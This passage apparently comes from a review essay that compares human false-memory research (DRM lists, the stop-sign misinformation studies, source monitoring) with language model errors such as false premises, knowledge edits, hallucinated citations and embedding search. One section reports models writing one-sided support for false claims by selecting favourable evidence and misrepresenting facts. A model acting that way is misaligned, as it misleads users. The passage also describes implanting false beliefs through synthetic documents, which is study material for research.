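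Global matching models, a third family of theories, account for false memories without spreading activation or a separate gist trace. In these models, memory stores each word as a set of features. At the test, people compare a word with all the stored sets at once, and the matches add up to a feeling of familiarity. According to Coane and colleagues, these models can explain the *dog* and *fall* results, as well as false memories for non-words and abstract images, but they explain the *river* lists less easily. None of the three theories easily explains all the findings.

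### Measuring gist separately from association

Researchers now have the separate measure of gist that Roediger and colleagues said was missing. In *How gist and association affect false memory*, Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) asked 150 students to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly the words in each of the 55 lists were related in meaning. The average ratings ranged from 2.04 to 6.54. The *sweet* list scored higher (5.55) than the *bitter* list (3.75), as fuzzy-trace theory would predict.

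Gist ratings and backward strength were moderately correlated (0.49), but lists with similar backward strength can differ widely in gist. The *army* and *black* lists have average backward strengths of 0.14 and 0.13, but gist ratings of 6.53 and 3.39. Nearly all the *army* words concern the military, while the *black* list includes *cat*, *funeral*, *ink* and *coal*. Recall and recognition rates did not differ greatly between the two lists. In the older norms, people recalled *army* 25% of the time and *black* 34% of the time, and recognised them 53% and 49% of the time. Evidence for any effect of gist therefore has to come from the full set of lists.

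Chang and colleagues also gave 530 students a recognition test without asking them to recall the lists first, because earlier recall had complicated the older recognition norms. They then predicted false memories from gist ratings and backward strength together, adjusting for other properties of the lists.

| Type of error | Coefficient for gist | Coefficient for backward strength |
|---|---|---|
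| False recognition, no earlier recall | 0.34 (significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |
| False recall, immediate | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.64 (significant) |

The result for recall is clear, and it held when the researchers used newer association norms. The result for recognition is less clear. Before any adjustment, gist and backward strength predicted false recognition about equally well, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. The two coefficients in the first row are also not very far apart, and the fact that only one is significant does not show that they differ.

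The two predictors also interacted. Backward strength mattered most for lists with a weak gist. For lists with a strong gist, it no longer significantly predicted false recognition, and it still predicted false recall, but less strongly. Chang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who notice a strong theme focus on it and pay less attention to what each word brings to mind.

Recall may favour backward strength partly because researchers measure that strength with free association, which, like recall, requires people to produce words. A recognition test presents the lure, so the lure only has to seem right. The type of recall test also matters. Brainerd and colleagues used lists of four words and tested recall only after eight lists. In ordinary free recall, they found an effect of gist but none of backward strength, probably because people remembered less of the exact wording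 by then and relied more on meaning.

The evidence supports a role for both processes. Activation helps explain why a particular word comes to mind, especially soon after people study the list, and gist helps explain why they accept a word that fits the theme. Huff and colleagues reach a similar view from studies that separate theme from association. So association is a cause of false memories in people, but probably not the only one.

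### What each theory predicts for a machine

In fuzzy-trace terms, a word list in a language model's context is close to a perfect verbatim trace, so the model should reject lures. It should start making human-like errors if someone replaces the list with a summary of its theme. A vector database that stores only a representation of meaning has little verbatim detail to help it reject lures. Fuzzy-trace theory and global matching both predict that it will accept many lures, as the database described earlier did.

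Under the activation-monitoring account, a model could also reject the lure, but it would do so by checking against the list, even though the list words may have made *sleep* highly active inside the model. If so, the model should make more errors when it answers without checking, even if the list is still available.

A yes-or-no answer could hide such activation. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* uses a more sensitive score for a test word q:

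a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

A score above 0 favours "old" and a score below 0 favours "new". Cao, Schooler and Zafarani compare this score to activation in ACT-R but do not assume that the two work alike. A model that rejects every lure might still give *sleep* a score much closer to 0 than it gives an unrelated word. If the score depends on association, the score should rise with the list's total backward strength, and unrelated fillers should make little difference. If it depends on gist, the *army* list should have a larger effect than the *black* list, and a list that mixes two meanings of *fall* should have a smaller effect than a list with a single theme.

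When a model answers a question from its weights, there is no word list, so the predictions change. Activation-monitoring then corresponds to the cause claim, in which strong links produce a wrong answer even though the model can give the right fact when asked another question. By analogy with fuzzy-trace theory, training may leave the general meaning of a fact but not its details, so the model gives a wrong answer of the right kind. Such errors should be rarer for facts that the training text repeats often, just as repeating a word list reduces false memories in people. Rewording a question to weaken its links to the wrong answer should help if association is the cause, but not if the model never stored the detail.

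## Does misinformation replace a memory or sit beside it?

With a DRM list, the false memory comes from the person's own associations. The error can also come from outside, when someone witnesses an event and later reads or hears a wrong detail about it. Psychologists call the resulting loss of accuracy the misinformation effect. If the person once had a correct memory, the wrong detail may have replaced it, or both may still exist and the person reports the wrong one. The same question arises for a language model when a prompt misleads it or further training teaches it a false fact.

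### The stop sign and the yield sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun drove up to a junction, turned right and knocked down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the others saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or the yield sign). This question named the right sign for 95 students and the wrong one for 100. Twenty minutes later, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before.

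Students picked the sign they had seen in the slides 75% of the time when the earlier question mentioned that sign, and 41% of the time when it mentioned the other one. The misled students therefore did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Misled people who picked the wrong sign may have remembered the right one but given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Loftus and colleagues repeated the test with 90 people and then told them that the questionnaire might have named the wrong sign. They asked each person which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong sign, only two answered both questions correctly. The check probably missed some people who had knowingly gone along, because even among misled people who had picked the right sign, only 31% answered both questions correctly.

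Another possibility was that many people had never noticed the sign. The researchers asked 90 other people to fill in a diagram of the scene from memory. When the diagram included a car near the junction, 60% of those who had seen the stop sign drew or named it correctly, as did 52% of those who had seen the yield sign. So at least half of each group had stored the sign.

The largest experiment, with 648 students, varied when they received the misleading questionnaire. Excluding those tested immediately, misled students were right 46% of the time when the questionnaire came just after the slides and 31.5% when it came just before the test. Students generally rated themselves surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but those who received the misleading question late were surer of their wrong answers.

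Loftus and colleagues proposed that the suggested sign had either altered the original memory or created a stronger one that suppressed it. They said they could not tell which from their data. Failing to recall the original doesn't prove it is gone, because the right cue might still bring it back. Loftus later argued that the new information had overwritten the old, and the idea that misinformation impairs memory dominated the field until the early 1980s.

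### What a forced choice can hide

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that these results did not require any memory loss. Suppose that 40% of people remember the stop sign and the other 60% have forgotten it or never noticed it. If nobody misleads them, those 60% guess between the two signs and half guess correctly, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

Now suppose a question mentions a yield sign. The people who remember the stop sign still choose it. Of the 60% who don't remember it, half pick the yield sign because they recall reading about it, and the other half guess as before. The group scores 40 + 15 = 55%, which is 15 points lower than before, even though the question made no one forget the stop sign.

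The skis experiment in the 1978 paper fits this arithmetic. Eighty people saw slides with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and some of them later read that the object was a shovel. They were right about such details 70.8% of the time without misinformation and 55.3% with it. If the 70.8% comes from memory plus guessing, about 42% of people remembered each detail. The whole effect would follow if a little over half of the rest went along with what they had read and the others guessed.

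The timing results also support McCloskey and Zaragoza. After two days, students whose questionnaire didn't mention a sign were already guessing, so they had little memory left to overwrite. Yet late misinformation had more influence at longer delays.

McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this by leaving the suggested item out of the test. In their experiments, a maintenance man repaired a chair with, say, a hammer, and some people later read that he had used a screwdriver. The test then offered a hammer and a wrench. People who had forgotten the hammer couldn't choose the screwdriver, so they had to guess. If the misinformation erased no memories, people who read it and people who didn't should both score 70%.

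Suppose instead that the misinformation overwrites the original memory in 15% of people, leaving 25% who remember it. On the original test, those 15% choose the suggested item and the 60% who never knew the original still guess, which again gives 25 + 30 = 55%. On the modified test, the 25% answer correctly and the other 75% guess, so overwriting predicts a score of 25 + 37.5 = 62.5%.

| What the misinformation does | Controls, either test | Misled, original test | Misled, modified test |
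|---|---|---|---|
| People who forgot go along with it | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| It replaces some people's memories | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with the modified test and found no significant difference in any of them. They concluded there was no evidence that misinformation impairs memory. But misled people scored lower in four of the six, and the average difference was 3 points. The modified test can easily miss a small loss, since people who lose the memory still guess right half the time.

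*Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) pooled 44 comparisons that used the modified test, only 14 of which had been statistically significant on their own. Misled people scored 71.7% and controls 75.8%, a difference too consistent to be due to chance. If people who lost access to the original memory still guessed correctly half the time, the 4-point gap means that misinformation caused this loss in about 8% of people.

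The gap was larger where controls remembered more, as one would expect, because misinformation can't impair a memory that people don't have. Payne and colleagues noted that unpublished results could have distorted this pattern, since researchers may not publish an experiment in which misled people happened to do better than controls.

A gap on the modified test still doesn't prove that the misinformation overwrote the original memory, because people would give the same answers if it had only made the memory harder to retrieve. Payne and colleagues counted both cases as memory impairment.

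### Where the debate stands

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, shows that misinformation lowers people's accuracy by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on average. Results varied so much between studies that there may be several related effects. Warning people after they had received the misinformation reduced the effect. A warning can't bring back an erased memory, so the part of the effect that it removes must have another cause, such as trust in the suggestion. The meta-analysis concludes that both memory and strategy contribute.

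Loftus took part in a recent replication, *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed people a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and, in a second session, gave them statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled people again reported the correct traffic sign less often. The researchers then offered four options instead of two and had people bet points according to their confidence, to encourage them to report what they really remembered. The effect became smaller but did not disappear.

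Wiechert and colleagues also presented the misleading information before the accident. Misinformation that comes first can't overwrite or block a memory that doesn't exist yet, but it could still affect what people report if it works just by leaving a more active memory. They found no misinformation effect, which counts against the activation explanation, though they cautioned that the change of order may itself explain the result. Even if the activation explanation is wrong, the experiment leaves open whether people keep only one version of the event or keep both, with the newer one blocking the older. People may also remember both signs but confuse where each came from.

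*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which people who accepted misinformation were not much more likely than others to make DRM errors. The two kinds of false memory may therefore have partly different causes, and a language model that resists one may not resist the other. The review also describes an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2024) in which witnesses interviewed by AI chatbots formed more false memories than those interviewed conventionally, and these memories persisted.

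### When the false detail is in the prompt

A false statement in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the original knowledge and the misinformation coexist. Researchers can test for the original knowledge by starting a new conversation without the false statement, where the model can still answer whatever it could before. With people, they can only compare a misled group with a control group, because they can't undo a witness's exposure to a misleading question.

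Models still often go along with false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five increasingly insistent prompts. For the claim that vitamin C cures colds, the mildest prompt might ask whether it does, and the strongest might demand a report, with citations, on how vitamin C cures colds. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The table shows how often six models from 2025 failed to challenge a false claim, averaged over the five levels of insistence.

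| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 26% |

Reasoning helped every model, though it helped some very little. At the most insistent level, models with reasoning failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims.

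McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies here too. A model may accept a false claim because it never had the correct fact, just as a witness may not have noticed the sign. The neutral question is the control. If a model also accepts the claim when the question doesn't include the false premise, the premise didn't cause the error. The effect of the premise is only the increase in agreement from the neutral question to the insistent ones, and agreement with false claims did rise with insistence.

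That increase may reflect compliance more than a change in what the model can answer. At the two strongest levels, the model is asked to write an article or report supporting the claim, and models can write one-sided text on request. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them. The reasoning selected favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts in 43% of cases, and expressed uncertainty in 57%. In many of these cases, the models probably had some information against the claim but did not use it in the answer.

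### When training changes the fact

Training a model on a false fact is a harder case because it changes the weights that held the original. Knowledge-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT find weights that matter for a particular fact and rewrite them directly, so that a model might answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Developers usually count the edit as a success if the model gives the new answer. Like the original stop-sign test, this doesn't show whether the new answer replaced the old one or the model still stores both and favors the new one.

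Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to undo such edits in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used many edited facts at once to train a "mask" that sets some of the edited weights to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7% of the time. With it, they preferred the original answer 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and editing method.

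The mask removed only 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer and had no access to the correct answers for the new facts, so that information must still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues found that an edit adds a strong signal to the model's internal activity. Later layers attend too strongly to this signal, which prevents them from retrieving the original fact. This corresponds to blocking in the debate about human memory. It is less surprising given that these editing methods change only one layer or a few neighbouring ones.

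Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered original answers by changing only the input and leaving the edited weights as they were. This avoids an objection to removing weights, since one could argue that the original was out of reach until the weights were removed. They learned a sequence of 16 vectors to put in front of a question, training it on 1,000 edited facts and testing it on 1,000 others. One edit had turned a quarterback into a midfielder, and with the sequence in place the model answered "quarterback" again. Across three models and five editing methods, the top answer matched the one from before the edit for 80% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could paste into a prompt, recovered 49%.

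This is close to the retrieval cue that Loftus and colleagues said a defender of coexistence could always appeal to. Some matches may be lucky, since a question about an athlete's position has few possible answers, but luck is unlikely to account for 80%. The learned sequences also improved factual recall in unedited models by 54% relative to ordinary prompting, so they may partly work by helping retrieval in general.

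Sometimes an ordinary sentence in the prompt is enough to bring back an edited model's original answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of an edited Llama 3 model that did this when the prompt also contained the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

Editing may have erased the unrecovered facts, or the mask and the learned sequences may have failed to retrieve them. All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

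Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is a more thorough way to implant a false fact. Developers generate thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the fact for granted, then continue training the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this works best when the documents agree with each other and state the false fact directly, and that how realistic they look matters much less. Repetition matters for people too. In one experiment described in the 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, misinformation had more effect when witnesses encountered it three times instead of once.

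*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the method sometimes fails to implant the fact, especially an implausible one, and that a model may only be playing a role in which the fact is true. The concern about role-playing is the same as the one about obliging students in 1978.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared fine-tuning models on false facts with supplying the facts in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They also trained models to accept any facts that appeared under a special tag in the prompt. The tag worked better than stating the facts to an ordinary model, but the models trained to use it gave way when a user pushed back over several turns. The models fine-tuned on documents kept to their answers better.

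If the fine-tuned model keeps giving the false fact when challenged, the training has reliably changed its answer, but the original fact may or may not still be in its weights. A fairer test, following McCloskey and Zaragoza, would have the model choose between the original fact and a new false one that the documents never mentioned. If it chose the original as often as it did before the training, the documents would have added a false fact without removing the original.

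## How do people and models lose track of where information came from?

A witness who reports a yield sign may remember the words "yield sign" accurately and be wrong only in thinking they came from the slides rather than from a question. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for working out where remembered information came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework for how people do this and why they fail.

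### Memories carry no source label

Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that a memory usually has no tag marking it as seen, imagined or dreamed, so people infer the source from what they remember. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about appearance, place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of mental effort, such as deliberately forming a picture.

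People also judge where a memory came from by whether it is plausible. Someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, but doubt the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day. Checks like this are slow, so people mostly rely on quick judgements and save the careful ones for when a mistake would be serious. Quick judgements can go wrong because memories from different sources can have similar qualities. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some real events. Errors become more common when two sources are similar, or when people are distracted or hurried.

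The activation-monitoring account similarly treats DRM errors as thoughts that people mistake for words they heard. In the framework, right and wrong attributions come from the same process, which would help explain why a false memory can feel like a true one.

### Familiar names that seem famous

The framework can explain almost any memory error after the fact. A better test is to change how well people can recall a source while keeping the information equally familiar. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) did this in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, using names of people who weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf.

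In their second experiment, 40 students read 40 of these names aloud. Half the students gave the names their full attention, while the others also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. The researchers then told everyone that none of the names they had read was famous, and asked them to pick out the famous people from a longer list. Anyone who remembered reading a name therefore knew it was not famous. The table shows how often students called each type of name famous.

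| Attention while reading | Non-famous, read earlier | Non-famous, new | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19% | 31% | 62% |
| Divided | 27% | 17% | 49% |

Students who had paid full attention to the list of non-famous names used their memory of it to judge that those names were not famous. The distracted students more often mistook the names for famous ones, even though they were more reluctant to call any name famous. On a later recognition test, they recognised only 30% of the names they had read, compared with 63% for the other group. But the names had become equally familiar to both groups. Jacoby and colleagues estimated that, when students in either group did not recognise a name, having read it made them 20 percentage points more likely to call it famous.

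A third experiment moved the distraction to the fame test, so everyone read the names with full attention. Distracted students judged 28% of the names they had read to be famous, compared with 14% of new names. Without distraction, the figures were 13% for names they had read and 18% for new ones. So people can have the information they need to identify a source and still fail to use it.

Literary Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity* describes a related 1989 study in which students judged the names either immediately after reading them or 24 hours later. Students tested immediately knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous, but Jacoby and colleagues report that a delay can mislead people much as distraction does.

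### Parts of two memories joined into one

People can mistakenly combine parts of separate memories. *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) gives the example of a man who meets a Mr Gillcrest and a Mr Rosemond, and later calls one of them "Mr Rosecrest".

In one of their experiments, 30 students studied six drawings of faces for 30 seconds each. The test included some new faces that combined the hair and mouth of one studied face with the eyes and nose of another. Students accepted 57% of these recombined faces, compared with 82% of the faces they had studied and 20% of faces in which half the features were new. On a confidence scale where 4 meant "very confident" and 5 "absolutely sure", they averaged 4.19 when they accepted a recombined face and 4.48 when they accepted a studied one. Different sets of students contributed to the two averages, so we can conclude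 little from the small gap.

In an experiment with two-syllable nonsense words, a warning about recombined syllables made people more reluctant to say "old" but no better at telling old words from new ones. False alarms fell from 33% to 19%, but hits also fell, from 93% to 84%. By the formula for d′ in the first section, sensitivity was 1.92 without the warning and 1.87 with it.

In another experiment, students accepted 13% of entirely new faces, 19% of faces with half their features from the studied faces, and 52% of recombined faces, whose features had all been studied. If recombined faces seemed familiar simply because the familiarity of their features added up, the rate for half-old faces should have been about halfway between the other two. Reinitz and colleagues concluded that people retrieve real parts and join them wrongly. People made the same kind of error when recalling sentences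 such as "The lawyer saw the bear". Thirteen of 24 students combined nouns from different sentences, but only three errors in the whole experiment paired a studied noun with one that had not been on the list.

### What does a model have in place of source cues?

A language model can refer back to the text in its context, but it has no memory of how a voice sounded or how hard it had to think. As it processes each token, an operation called attention compares that token with earlier ones and draws most on those that match best. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* also describes induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier passage matching the current one and copy what came next. In principle, these mechanisms let a model check whether two things appeared together.

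Cao, Schooler and Zafarani tested how well this works by giving GPT-4.1 a long list of pairs, each linking an invented object name to an invented location name. They varied the "fan", the number of studied pairs that a name appears in, from 1 to 20. The model then had to say whether it had seen each test pair before. Each of the five rounds tested 980 pairs from the list and 980 pairs made by recombining its names, for a total of 9,800 test questions.

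The table sets the results beside two older experiments with people, by Reder and Ross (1983) and by Wickelgren and Corbett (1977).

| Who was tested | Increase in fan | Hits | False alarms to recombined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97.0% to 98.8% | 16.9% to 52.5% |
| People, 1983 | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
| People, 1977 | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |

As names appeared in more studied pairs (a higher "fan"), GPT-4.1 increasingly accepted recombined pairs it had not read, while still recognizing the pairs it had read. The ACT-R equation predicts that a higher fan weakens the evidence for studied pairs. Instead, their average log-odds score rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, while the score for recombined pairs rose from −4.7 to 0, where "old" and "new" are equally likely. Global matching models predict both increases, since pairs made of frequently studied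 names match more of the list. By our d′ formula, sensitivity fell from 2.84 to 2.19, so the model became worse at telling the two kinds of pairs apart as well as more likely to answer "old".

The test itself may have contributed to the false alarms. The model answered each question with the list and every earlier question from that round still in its context. False alarms rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280, while hits stayed high. The researchers mixed the fan levels at random, so the growing context can't explain the fan effect by itself. But a name with a fan of 20 also appeared in about 40 test questions, compared with two for a name with a fan of 1. To answer correctly, the model had to distinguish what was on the list from what had appeared only in a question, which is a source-monitoring problem.

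The highest fan levels also pose a problem. The paper describes 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which allows only 400 pairs. With a fan of 20, all 400 would be on the study list, leaving none to use as new pairs. Either the materials differed from this description or some of the "false alarms" were correct answers. The increase begins at a fan of 3, where many pairs are unused, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the 52.5% figure.

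GPT-4.1's errors look like people's conjunction errors, but the causes may differ. Reinitz and colleagues argued against familiarity as the main cause in people, while familiarity seems to fit the model's results well.

### Invented citations

When a model answers from its weights, it has no list of sources to check. The most familiar result is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, often with real names attached. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah S. Richardson, a professor who had seen such references in her students' work, learned from a journal editor about one involving her own work.

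Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in databases have always made some references impossible to match to a real work, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. Partly by projecting forward from August, they estimated that the four collections they studied would contain 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

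Readers can't tell from a published paper which model produced a reference or what it was asked. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues therefore removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). In 55.4% of responses, the models cited papers that the researchers could not find in any of four databases. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

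Models also made mistakes about papers that do exist. Among references to a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually right and the other names were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus named the authors correctly for 78.7% of them and Sonnet for 28.7%. A full author list is harder to get right than a year, since one wrong name counts as an error. Even so, the difference between the two models shows that a model can be good at identifying papers but bad at naming their authors. Similarly, Jacoby's students could find a name familiar without knowing why.

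It is less clear how many invented references recombine real parts. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 hallucinated references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He labelled 66 as total fabrications and 27 as blends of real and invented details. One blend cited a real paper but left out two of its authors, added another and named the wrong conference. But the "total fabrications" often had real parts too. One was a nonexistent article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" attributed to a real engineering journal.

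Zhao and colleagues found that the names on hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. The researchers they did match had published 68.8% more papers than those named on comparable real references. This resembles the fan effect, since a prolific author's name appears with many titles in the training text. But a model would produce the same pattern if it had no information about the paper and generated a common name in the field.

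These error rates may already be out of date. The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and a model with web search can copy a reference from a database. In November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

### When is it really misattribution?

If a prompt contains two reports and the model credits a finding to the wrong one, "misattribution" is literally correct, because the right source is in the context. The model made nearly the same kind of error in the fan experiment when it accepted a link between two names that had come from separate pairs.

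A reference that lists invented co-authors for a real paper misattributes it, but the model didn't necessarily confuse two sources. It may never have learned the full author list and so filled the gap with plausible names. Giving the model the title and asking separately for the authors would help distinguish the two cases, much as Hu and colleagues asked separately about each scientist.

A person who forgets where they read something did once read it somewhere. But when a language model cites a paper that doesn't exist, "misattribution" doesn't accurately describe the error, because there was no source to lose track of. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require a model to store which document a fact came from, although the model can learn a source that the text mentions.

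A model can also accurately reproduce an error that was already in its training text. One of the nonexistent papers in Ansari's sample had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper. A model may have learned it there, though a human author could also have copied it. Such copying seems uncommon. Fifty of the passages used by Topaz and colleagues had originally been published with a fabricated reference, and the references the models invented barely resembled the published ones.

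### Training a model to name its sources

Researchers have tried to give models the source label that human memories lack. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that assigns every pretraining document a unique identifier. In a second stage, the model is trained to answer questions and give the identifier of the document each answer came from.

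Writing practice questions for every document would be expensive, so the second stage covers only some documents. The researchers then test the model on the rest. This matters because a model could memorise the right identifiers for its practice questions without learning to connect other facts to their sources. The paper concludes that the training makes attribution possible.

The model still has to generate an identifier learned this way, just as it generates the rest of its answer. It could confuse two documents on similar subjects and give the wrong identifier, just as people confuse similar sources. But researchers could look up both documents in the training text. If the fact was in one and the model named the other, the error would be a literal misattribution.

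## Do models falsely recognise words missing from a list they have read?

Several research groups have given language models DRM lists, and the models usually answer correctly that *sleep* was not there, as one would expect while the exact list is still in their context. In more informative experiments, the models no longer have the exact list, and some then accept lures about as often as people do.

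### With the list in the prompt

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave each of six open-weight models a set of DRM lists in the first message of a chat, then asked about one word at a time. The model had to answer "Z" if the word had been on a list and "M" if it had not. They used 30 versions of the prompt, since small changes in wording or punctuation can change a model's answers, and did not ask the models to reason step by step. The paper seems to describe the same experiment as *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

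In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani gave GPT-4.1 eight lists of fifteen words, then 48 test words. The table shows how often each model answered that a word had been on a list, next to the results of Roediger and McDermott's first experiment.

| Model or group | Lures | Unrelated or control words | Words on the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
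| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | 100% |
| People, 1995 | 84% | 2% | 86% |

Gemma 2 9B made the most human-like errors, rejecting only 79.8% of the lures but all of the control words. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted control words just as often, so it had a general bias towards answering yes. The larger model in each family made almost no errors of either kind.

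The human baseline in this study is uncertain. The main text says people accepted 70% of the lures on these lists, but the appendix gives their accuracy as 63%, which would mean they accepted only 37%. Either way, all six models accepted fewer lures than people did.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani describe GPT-4.1's results as highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, since GPT-4.1 accepted lures more often than other new words, but the size is very different. Using z scores as before, the gap between lures and unrelated words is:

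z(0.114) − z(0.053) = −1.21 − (−1.62) ≈ 0.4

The same calculation gave 2.1 for the students in Miller and Wolford's experiment. GPT-4.1 also accepted every list word but only about one lure in nine. Even the small gap is uncertain. Only eight of the 48 test words were lures for lists the model had read, so one lure changes the acceptance rate on a test by 12.5 percentage points. Two smaller models in the same study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure. It is fairer to say that GPT-4.1 showed a weak version of the effect and the other two showed none.

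Cao, Schooler and Zafarani also had GPT-4.1 solve maths problems between the lists and the test, as people often do in memory experiments. It still recognised every list word, but for a model the delay only adds text after the list.

Both groups recorded token probabilities in other experiments, but they report only the answers for lures. So the list words may have made a "yes" to *sleep* more probable, but not enough to change the answer.

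A weaker model can make mistakes when it is asked about the list later in a chat. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave Mistral 7B a list of 48 words and then asked about words on the list, strong associates of list words, rhymes and unrelated words. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model made no mistakes. When the list came in the first message and the questions followed later in the chat, it said that 47% of the associates were on the list, along with 41% of the unrelated words and only 46% of the words that were actually on it.

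These errors look more like guessing than false memory. When Chauvet asked the model for the first word on the list, the second and so on, its answers came from some other list, and in one run they were all edible fruits. In Tulving's original experiment with people, false alarms after a delay were also similar for associates (20%) and unrelated words (18%), but people still recognised 71% of the words they had studied. A delay doesn't always cause this problem, since de Langis and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy as their chats went on.

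### Searching by similarity

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the vector database from the first section retrieves the items whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) ran the DRM test on this kind of search in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, and the same group repeated it in *The Price of Meaning*.

Researchers used an embedding model called BGE-large to convert 24 published DRM lists and their lures into vectors. They counted a word as recognised if its similarity score passed a threshold, which they set so that no unrelated word would pass. At that threshold, 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) still passed.

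Both papers compare this with a human rate of about 55%. But that is the rate of false *recall* in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, whereas the database was tested on recognition. In a recognition test, Miller and Wolford's students accepted 81% of the lures that were not on the lists, so the papers' close match comes from comparing two different tasks.

The rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. With a smaller one, MiniLM, only 5 of 24 lures (20.8%) passed. Ray Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they embedded single words with a model designed for sentences, and that other models might give different rates. With both embedding models, some lures pass when no unrelated word does.

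A search that matches exact words instead of meanings accepted no lures. But its results agreed with the semantic search's on only 15.5% of queries, so it would often miss relevant texts that used different words. *The Price of Meaning* presents this as an unavoidable trade-off between usefulness and false recall.

The first paper gives the threshold for BGE-large as 0.82 and the second gives it as 0.864, although both use the same lists and report the same figure for lures, 58.3%. The second paper gives 0.82 as the threshold for MiniLM. It also describes trying thresholds in steps of 0.01, which could not produce 0.864. The discrepancy is unexplained, and may come from a different way of computing the scores or a mistake in one of the papers. All five researchers are affiliated with the company Sentra, and both papers declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs, so an independent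 replication would be useful.

### Can a stricter threshold keep the lure out?

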